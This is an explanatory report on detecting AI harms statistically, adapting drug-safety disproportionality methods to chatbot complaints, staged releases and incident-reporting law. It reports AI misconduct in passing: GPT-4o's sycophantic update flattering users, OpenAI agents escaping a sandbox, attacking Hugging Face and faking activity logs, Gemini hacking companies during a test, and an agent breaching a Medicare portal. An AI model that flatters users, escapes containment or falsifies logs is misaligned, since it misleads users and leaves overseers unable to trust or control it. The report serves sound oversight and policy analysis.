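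Regulators therefore often look at the mix of reports instead of the number. This is called disproportionality analysis, and it asks whether one kind of harm makes up an unusually large share of a drug's reports. An invented example:

| | Liver injury | All other reports |
|---|---|---|
| Drug X | a = 20 | b = 180 |
| All other drugs | c = 500 | d = 49,500 |

Liver injury accounts for 10% of the reports on drug X and 1% of those on other drugs, so the proportional reporting ratio is 10. A closely related measure compares odds instead of shares:

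reporting odds ratio = (a ÷ b) ÷ (c ÷ d) = (20 ÷ 180) ÷ (500 ÷ 49,500) = 11

Dividing and multiplying this ratio by e^(1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d)) gives a 95% interval, here 6.9 to 17.6. One common rule flags a drug for review if the proportional reporting ratio is at least 2, there are at least three reports, and the chi-squared statistic is at least 4.

The method works without a denominator because several unknowns cancel. If twice as many people take drug X, or if its users become twice as likely to report any side effect, a and b both double and the ratio stays at 11. If doctors become more likely to report liver injuries from every drug, a and c rise by the same proportion and the ratio doesn't change.

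Publicity specifically about liver injury from drug X does not cancel out of the ratio. If it doubles reports of that combination, the ratio rises to 22, just as it would if the drug had become twice as likely to damage the liver. The New Zealand broadcasts probably had this kind of effect, because they named both the tablet and the symptoms.

The ratio can also mislead when nobody's habits have changed. If drug X became twice as harmful in every way, the ratio would still be 11. If it became safer in every way except for the liver, so that b fell to 90, the ratio would rise to 22. And if patients sent in 1,620 extra reports about a harmless change in taste, the ratio would fall to 1.1 and almost hide the liver problem, an effect statisticians call masking.

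The ratio also depends on who takes the drug. A medicine for people with liver disease will have many reports of liver problems even if it causes none. The interval assumes that reports are independent. If every report in the table appeared four times, the ratio would stay at 11 but the interval would shrink to between 8.7 and 13.9, even though the copies add no information.

A high ratio is therefore a reason to examine the cases. It doesn't measure the risk to a patient.

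### Comparing one chatbot's complaints with another's

Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, include adverse event reporting, a term familiar from drug regulation, among their principles for governing AI. If a public body collected complaints about many chatbots in one place, it could compare them in the same way. Suppose the complaints in one quarter were:

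| | Self-harm | All other complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 24 | 376 |
| Other chatbots | 80 | 3,920 |

The reporting odds ratio is 3.1, with a 95% interval of 2.0 to 5.0. If chatbot A tripled its users and the new users resembled the old ones, the number of self-harm complaints would rise to 72 but the ratio would stay the same. This is an advantage over a simple count because these products grow fast.

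But complaints unrelated to safety can change the ratio. If an outage brought 1,000 angry messages about chatbot A, the ratio would fall to 0.85. The analyst could exclude complaints about outages, prices and lost passwords, preferably by a rule set in advance, since each exclusion changes the result.

Fair comparisons are also hard to find. Mengesha and colleagues note that platforms offering chatbot characters are popular with teenagers, and in a 2025 survey 12% of American teenagers said they used AI companions for emotional support. A companion app would probably have a larger share of self-harm complaints than a coding assistant even if it handled every such conversation well. Comparing companion apps with each other, or comparing users of the same age, would remove some of this difference.

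Comparing successive versions of one product might be better still, because many of the users would be the same. A new "report a problem" button would barely distort the comparison if it increased all complaints equally. A new menu with "self-harm" as an option would distort it more because it would prompt that particular complaint, as Google's search suggestions may have prompted searches for influenza.

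This kind of comparison can't detect a fault that all the products share. If every chatbot became twice as likely to encourage self-harm, both numbers in the first column would double and the ratio would still be 3.1. This is a serious weakness when companies copy each other's training methods or build different products on the same model.

Existing incident databases are a poor source for the calculation. The AI Incident Database has too few entries on chatbots and self-harm to divide among products. Journalists also choose stories about a particular product and a particular harm, and publicity that specific doesn't cancel out. The many incidents with no known developer wouldn't fit in either row. Deepfakes are probably the hardest case, because a victim who has only the video usually can't tell which program made it.

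## How could an alarm on unverified AI reports be built, and what should it set off?

A company that runs an AI system already has most of the data that public incident databases lack. It knows how many conversations took place, when they happened and which version of the model answered. In 2025, faults degraded the answers of Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic could work out that one fault had affected 16% of requests to one model in the worst hour, which nobody could have calculated from news articles or social media posts.

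With such records, a company could build an alarm on complaints that nobody has checked yet. A simple version, which is an illustration and not an existing system, would adapt the equation from Buenos Aires:

complaints = (θb × conversations) + (θh × harmful conversations)

Here θb is the number of background complaints per conversation, and θh is the number of complaints each harmful conversation adds. Conversations replace population and days, and harmful conversations replace confirmed cases.

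To confirm harm, staff would read a random sample of conversations and decide which were harmful, for example because the chatbot encouraged self-harm. They would then look up how many of those users had complained. If 40 of 400 harmed users had, θh would be about 0.10 ± 0.015. The random sample includes harmed users who never complained. An investigator who learns of harms only from reports would miss them, and so couldn't measure θh.

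Random samples work well for common faults. If 1% of conversations are harmful, a sample of 10,000 will contain about 100 harmful ones. But if only 20 in a million are harmful, staff would have to read 20 million conversations to find about 400.

Software could first pick out suspicious conversations for staff to read. Suppose it flags one conversation in 1,000 and catches half of all the harmful ones. Then 1% of flagged conversations are harmful, and staff would find 400 by reading 40,000. They would still know very little about the half the software missed. If they read 40,000 unflagged conversations and found no harm, the rate among those could still be as high as 75 per million (the upper 95% limit), several times the rate they were trying to measure.

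### Comparing versions during a staged release

Companies often give a new version to a small share of users first and to everyone else later, a practice known as a staged release. If the company picks the first users at random, both groups read the same news, see the same complaint button and use the chatbot in the same week. A widely reported lawsuit may double complaints, but it should double them in both groups. A lasting difference in complaints per conversation is then probably due to the new version or to chance. (Some people complain about any change, so the first few days may be misleading.)

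Suppose a chatbot has a billion conversations a week. With the old version, 20 in every million conversations are harmful, and one harmed user in ten complains. Adding 3 background complaints per million gives a total of 5 per million. A new version that was twice as harmful would produce 7. With 5% of the traffic, the new version would get about 100 complaints in two days, compared with 71 at the old rate. The excess of 29 is 3.3 standard errors, and dividing it by θh (0.1) gives about 290 extra harmful conversations. If the variance of the complaints were twice their mean, the excess would take three to four days to reach 3 standard errors.

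A smaller company would have to wait far longer. With 10 million conversations a week and the same rates, a release to 5% of users would take about half a year to produce an excess of 3 standard errors. A release to half of users would shorten this to about five weeks, but about 500 extra harmful conversations would occur before the alarm, compared with about 240 in the slower release.

A comparison between versions shows only whether harm has changed, so it can't detect a fault that both versions share. The random sample can detect such a fault because it measures how common harm is. But staff who read a conversation don't learn what the user did afterwards, and dependence on a chatbot that develops over months may appear long after the release is complete.

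The alarm would also miss harm to people who aren't users, such as someone whose face appears in a deepfake, because they have no conversation to report. The company doesn't see what people do with models they have downloaded, either. When a company's own agents misbehave during a test, as Claude did when it filed visa applications, there may be no user to complain, so the company has to search its logs.

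### Complaints about Claude

Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) provides a good test of the sketch, although the faults it describes made answers worse and aren't known to have injured anyone. The first bug appeared on 5 August and sent about 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to the wrong servers. Two more bugs followed on 25 and 26 August. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers caused many more to be misrouted, and the share peaked at 16% two days later.

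Users' early complaints looked like normal variation. Each bug caused different symptoms on different platforms, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Anthropic as saying that this produced a "confusing mix of reports". Complaints jumped on 29 August, but staff didn't immediately connect the jump with that day's change.

To test whether the equation would have caught the first bug sooner, suppose Sonnet 4 had a million conversations a day, one in 1,000 normally led to a complaint, and misrouted ones were ten times as likely to. With 0.8% misrouted, complaints would rise from 1,000 a day to 1,072. If the daily total normally had a standard deviation of 10%, or 100 complaints, no reasonable threshold would catch that rise. With 16% misrouted, complaints would reach 2,440, an obvious increase. An alarm on the total would therefore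 have missed the bug at first, much as Anthropic's staff did, and gone off only around 29 August.

But if the complaints were grouped by server, the 8,000 misrouted conversations would produce 80 complaints a day instead of the normal 8, an excess of about 25 standard errors on the first day. So "version" in the sketch has to mean everything that can affect an answer, including the model, the servers and the instructions the company adds.

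Someone also has to think of grouping complaints by server. An alarm that covered 5 models, 3 kinds of hardware, 4 ways of reaching the model and 10 types of complaint would run 600 tests a day, and at a threshold of 3 it would raise a false alarm most days. The excess in the example is large enough that a threshold of 5 would still catch it, with very few false alarms.

Reading a random sample of conversations might have been harder than the arithmetic. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation that its privacy controls limit when engineers can see conversations, particularly those that users haven't submitted as feedback. A random sample would have to include those conversations. A company could ask some users for permission, but people who agree may differ from those who don't.

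Something similar happened again in 2026. On 4 March, Anthropic reduced the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code, its programming tool. On 26 March, a bug began deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and on 16 April, a new instruction to write briefly made the model's code worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes users' complaints as "challenging to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback at first". Fortune (2026) reported that executives initially attributed the problems to changes the company had announced.

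The bug in idle sessions had passed code reviews, automated tests and use by Anthropic's own staff, and it took over a week to find. Comparing sessions that had been idle with those that hadn't might have revealed it quickly. Anthropic promised more gradual releases for changes that could make the model less capable, which would make such comparisons easier.

In both years, users noticed problems that the company's tests had missed, which is encouraging for an alarm based on complaints. But companies publish such accounts when the complaints turn out to be right. Users may have complained just as loudly in other months when nothing was wrong, so we can't tell from these two cases how many alarms would be false.

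### A version that users liked

OpenAI's withdrawal of an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 is a harder test. The update made ChatGPT sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that a trial with a small number of users before the release suggested that they liked the update. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users.

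With such a fault, θh can be negative. Suppose one ordinary conversation in 1,000 leads to a complaint, but only one sycophantic conversation in 2,000 does, because people enjoy being told they are right. If the share of sycophantic conversations rose from 5% to 25%, complaints would fall by about 10%. An alarm set to detect a rise would not go off, and the company might mistake the drop for an improvement. OpenAI had also used user ratings to train the update, and it thinks this probably made the problem worse.

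The random sample would do much better here. If staff read 500 conversations from each version, they would find about 25 sycophantic ones in the old version and 125 in the new, a difference of almost 9 standard errors. But they would have to be looking for sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time, but its pre-release checks did not include a test for it. Staff who read the sample would need a way to record that something seemed wrong even if it fitted no category, and someone would have to take those notes as seriously as the numbers.

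OpenAI recognised the problem quickly once everyone had the update. It began the release on Thursday 24 April, finished it on Friday and monitored usage and feedback over the weekend. By Sunday the fault was clear, and staff changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If the company had limited the update to 5% of them over that weekend, it would have exposed about 25 million people instead. It would have had far fewer public complaints to learn from, though probably still enough.

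### How likely must the harm be before a company acts?

OpenAI withdrew the update without waiting for proof that it had injured anyone. Whether that is sensible depends on the cost of withdrawing a version and on how much harm the withdrawal would prevent. If p is the probability that the harm is real, acting is worth it on average when:

p × loss avoided > cost of acting

or, put differently, when p is greater than the cost of acting divided by the loss avoided.

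Suppose a harmful version would cause a loss of 50 if it stayed in use, in whatever units the company chooses. Reviewing a sample of conversations causes a loss of 1, so it is worth doing if the probability of real harm exceeds 1 ÷ 50, or 2%. Withdrawing the version causes a loss of 20, because users lose its improvements and the company has to repeat work, so it is worth doing only if the probability exceeds 20 ÷ 50, or 40%.

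In an earlier example, 6.5% of alarms were real. Such an alarm would justify a review but not a withdrawal. Suppose a review finds harm in 80% of real cases and wrongly finds harm in 2% of false alarms. If it finds harm, the probability that the alarm is real rises from 6.5% to about 74%, and the company should withdraw the version. If it doesn't, the probability falls to 1.4%, and the company can close the case.

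The 2% threshold is slightly too low, because a review prevents harm only if it leads to a withdrawal, which costs another 20. Including that cost and the review's mistakes raises the threshold to about 5.7%. The 6.5% alarm is just above this, so it is still worth reviewing.

The starting odds matter as much as the costs. The 6.5% came from a case where one day in 1,000 had real harm and the alarm was 70 times as likely on such a day as on a quiet one. If one new release in 20 had a serious fault, the same alarm just after a release would put the probability of real harm at about 79%, high enough to justify withdrawing the version without a review. So it makes sense for a company to react more strongly to complaints in the days after a change.

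A company may also weigh a withdrawal differently from its users. If it bears only 10 of the 50 in losses but the full withdrawal cost of 20, withdrawing isn't worth it for the company even when the harm is certain. This is one of the better arguments for involving a regulator.

### A vaccine suspended after 15 reports

Health agencies sometimes have to make this choice with very little evidence. RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, went on sale in the United States in 1998. By early July 1999, the national voluntary reporting system had received 15 reports of vaccinated infants with intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into another and blocks it. Twelve of the infants had fallen ill within a week of a dose.

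Doctors had given about 1.5 million doses, and about 51 in 100,000 infants have an intussusception in any year, so about 15 would have one in the week after a dose even if the vaccine were harmless. The 12 reported cases were therefore no more than chance would produce, but voluntary reports usually miss many cases, so the true number could have been far higher. Most of the infants had fallen ill after their first dose, which also suggested a link to the vaccine, as did early results from two small studies, though neither was conclusive.

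On 16 July the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended that doctors postpone the vaccine until November, while it ran a larger study. The pause did fairly little harm because rotavirus in the United States spreads mostly in winter and spring. The manufacturer withdrew the vaccine in October. The study later found that the risk was more than 20 times the normal level from 3 to 14 days after the first dose, or roughly one extra case per 5,000 to 10,000 infants vaccinated.

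Suspending the rotavirus vaccine was a good decision for the United States, where few children died of rotavirus. Worldwide, the virus killed about one child in 300. A vaccine that prevented even half of those deaths would have saved more than ten children for each case of intussusception it caused. Withdrawing it therefore did more harm than it prevented in poor countries, and even certainty that the vaccine caused intussusception could not have justified withdrawal there. New rotavirus vaccines didn't become widely available until 2006.

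A company that suspends a chatbot version could copy the best part of this decision by setting a date to review the suspension and starting a study that could settle the question by then. It would also have to consider what users would do without that version. If they would go back to an older one that handles conversations about suicide worse, withdrawing the new one could do more harm than good.

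### Single events and trends in the law

An alarm of this kind produces evidence of an excess, but current AI laws require companies to report individual events.

| Rule | What companies must report | Deadline | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incidents with the most powerful general-purpose models | Without undue delay | 2 August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents with a likely causal link to a high-risk system | 15 days, or less for the gravest | High-risk duties start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
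| California, SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Essentially the same incidents as in California | 72 hours | Start of 2027 |
| US federal process | Incidents involving advanced models | Immediately, but with no clear basis in law | Begun in October 2026 |
| EU Medical Device Regulation, Article 88 | Statistically significant increases in less serious incidents | No fixed number of days | 26 May 2021 |

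The EU AI Act treats general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, separately from high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act to postpone the duties for high-risk systems, so Article 73 will have little effect before the end of 2027. The amendment also gives the EU's AI Office sole supervision of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

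Under the original wording of Article 73, a provider must report an incident as soon as it has established a causal link to its system, or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link", and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.73*, a compliance summary, lists shorter limits of ten days for a death and two days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

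A test of this kind can fail even when the statistical evidence is very strong. Suppose a company expects 400 reports of serious self-harm among its users in a year and receives 520. The excess of 120 is 6 standard errors, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. If the chatbot caused the whole excess, it caused 120 of the 520 cases, or 23%. Any one case probably had another cause, so the company could reasonably argue that it didn't have to report any of them.

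The rule for medical devices deals with this problem. Article 88 requires manufacturers to report "any statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity" of incidents that aren't serious, or of expected side effects, if the increase could upset the balance between the device's benefits and risks. The manufacturer must state in advance how often it expects such incidents, over what period it will count them and how it will test for an increase. Some AI products already fall under this rule because they are medical devices, but a general chatbot normally doesn't.

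Article 88 has weaknesses as a model for AI. It sets no significance level, so a manufacturer could choose a method that almost never raises an alarm. It also leaves serious incidents to another article, which requires manufacturers to report them individually. A version for chatbots would have to cover trends in serious harm too, because nobody can establish the cause of such harm case by case.

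The American federal process is the least settled. In October 2026 the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a new task force on advanced AI, said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and asked Emil Michael, a defence official, to design a process for this. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes voluntary guidance that three federal agencies published the day after the task force's first formal meeting. The agencies define a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls, whether or not anyone outside the company is affected. The guidance also covers near misses. But Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, write that no federal law clearly requires companies to report when their agents break out.

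### Why California didn't require a report on the Hugging Face attack

When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, California was the only US state with a law in force on such incidents. A state official, Jonathan Snow, told a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

This is because of how the law defines a critical safety incident. The text published by Counsel Stack lists four kinds, and three require actual harm: death or injury after someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, death or injury after a developer loses control of a model, or harm from a "catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over a billion dollars in damage, in a single incident. The attack on Hugging Face isn't known to have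 injured anyone or caused damage on that scale.

The fourth kind covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, even if no harm results. This clause could arguably have applied, because Mission Local reports that investigators found the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. The law makes an exception only for evaluations designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* therefore goes further than the text when it says that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The stronger argument against a duty to report is probably that deceiving a company to cheat on a test doesn't clearly show a higher risk of catastrophe.

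California's legislature chose this narrow definition. San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* reported that lawmakers had weakened a provision on hacking so that it applied only when someone suffered physical harm. A spokesperson for the state's Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

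Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents to that office, which may review them but doesn't have to. This channel would be a poor source for a statistical alarm because people filling in the form are asked to explain why the incident qualifies as critical, according to the reporting section, also published by Counsel Stack. A parent who thinks a chatbot harmed their child could rarely explain that.

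In Europe, OpenAI did report the attack. The AI Office considered the report insufficient and opened an investigation, according to Fischer and Presta. Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to report it. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that it had to, but that future incidents may not have to be reported. Fischer and Presta think the definition arguably doesn't cover the attack, since it caused no death, injury or serious damage to property. If lawyers can't agree on the best-documented incident so far, companies will often be able to argue that they don't have to report a less clear one.

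### Should companies have to report more?

Supporters of wider duties can point to two cases, both described by Fischer and Presta, in which companies were slow to disclose incidents when the decision was left to them. OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and then wrote to a general public inbox. Google took nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only after the Wall Street Journal asked.

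GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (Kara, 2026) recommends that mandatory reports also cover near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but didn't (*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, 2025). Other recommendations include independent investigations of the most serious cases and rules on which data companies must keep. Support for some change is fairly broad. OpenAI itself asked for California's law to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, 2026). In November, advisers to the state proposed wider incident reporting and a power to order emergency shutdowns (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). These proposals are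 not yet law.

Near misses would help a statistical alarm because they are more common than harms. If harms rose from two a year to four, the excess would be only 1.4 standard errors. If each harm came with 50 near misses, near misses would rise from 100 to 200, an excess of 10 standard errors. But companies have more freedom to decide what counts as a near miss than as a harm, so the number may depend on how carefully they look.

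GovAI's seven recommendations all concern individual incidents. A duty modelled on Article 88 would add a requirement to report significant rises in complaints. A company would tell the regulator in advance which complaints it counts and what threshold it uses, then report any significant rise together with the number of conversations. The regulator could then see how often alarms went off and what the reviews found.

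One objection is the work of reviewing false alarms. A company that ran 10,000 tests a week at a threshold of 3 would have about 700 false alarms a year. If each took one person a day to review, they would occupy about three full-time staff, which OpenAI could easily afford but a start-up might not be able to. SB 53 already limits its duties to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and a rule on trends could have a similar limit. Small companies would also receive too few complaints for the method to work well.

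A more serious objection is that most alarms would be false. If 6.5% are real, companies would be wrongly blamed for harm in 14 out of every 15. Publishing an alarm could also prompt more complaints, as the broadcasts about thyroid tablets did in New Zealand, and these would seem to confirm it. So companies should probably send unreviewed alarms to the regulator in confidence. California already exempts incident reports from its public records law, and from 2027 its emergency office must publish an anonymised summary each year. But if alarms are confidential, users might go on using a harmful product while the regulator waits for the review.

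Wider duties could also discourage companies from looking for problems. Hoefer points out that the more candid a report is, the more it can help someone suing the company. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests protecting companies from liability arising from taking part in the reporting scheme. It also suggests that companies which join voluntarily pay a deposit and get it back gradually if they report in good faith. GovAI recommends piloting such legal protection first. The protection would have to cover only the act of reporting, not the harm itself, or a company could escape responsibility for an injury by being the first to report it.

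In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, Dixon and Frase (2024) favour combining mandatory reports with voluntary ones and reports from the public. That would make it harder for a company to hide an incident, since someone else could report it.

Complaint counts are especially easy to manipulate. A company that moved its complaint button somewhere less visible would receive fewer complaints and appear safer, even if its chatbot were just as harmful. A regulator could guard against this by also asking for the results of the random sample, because hiding the button doesn't change what staff find when they read the conversations.
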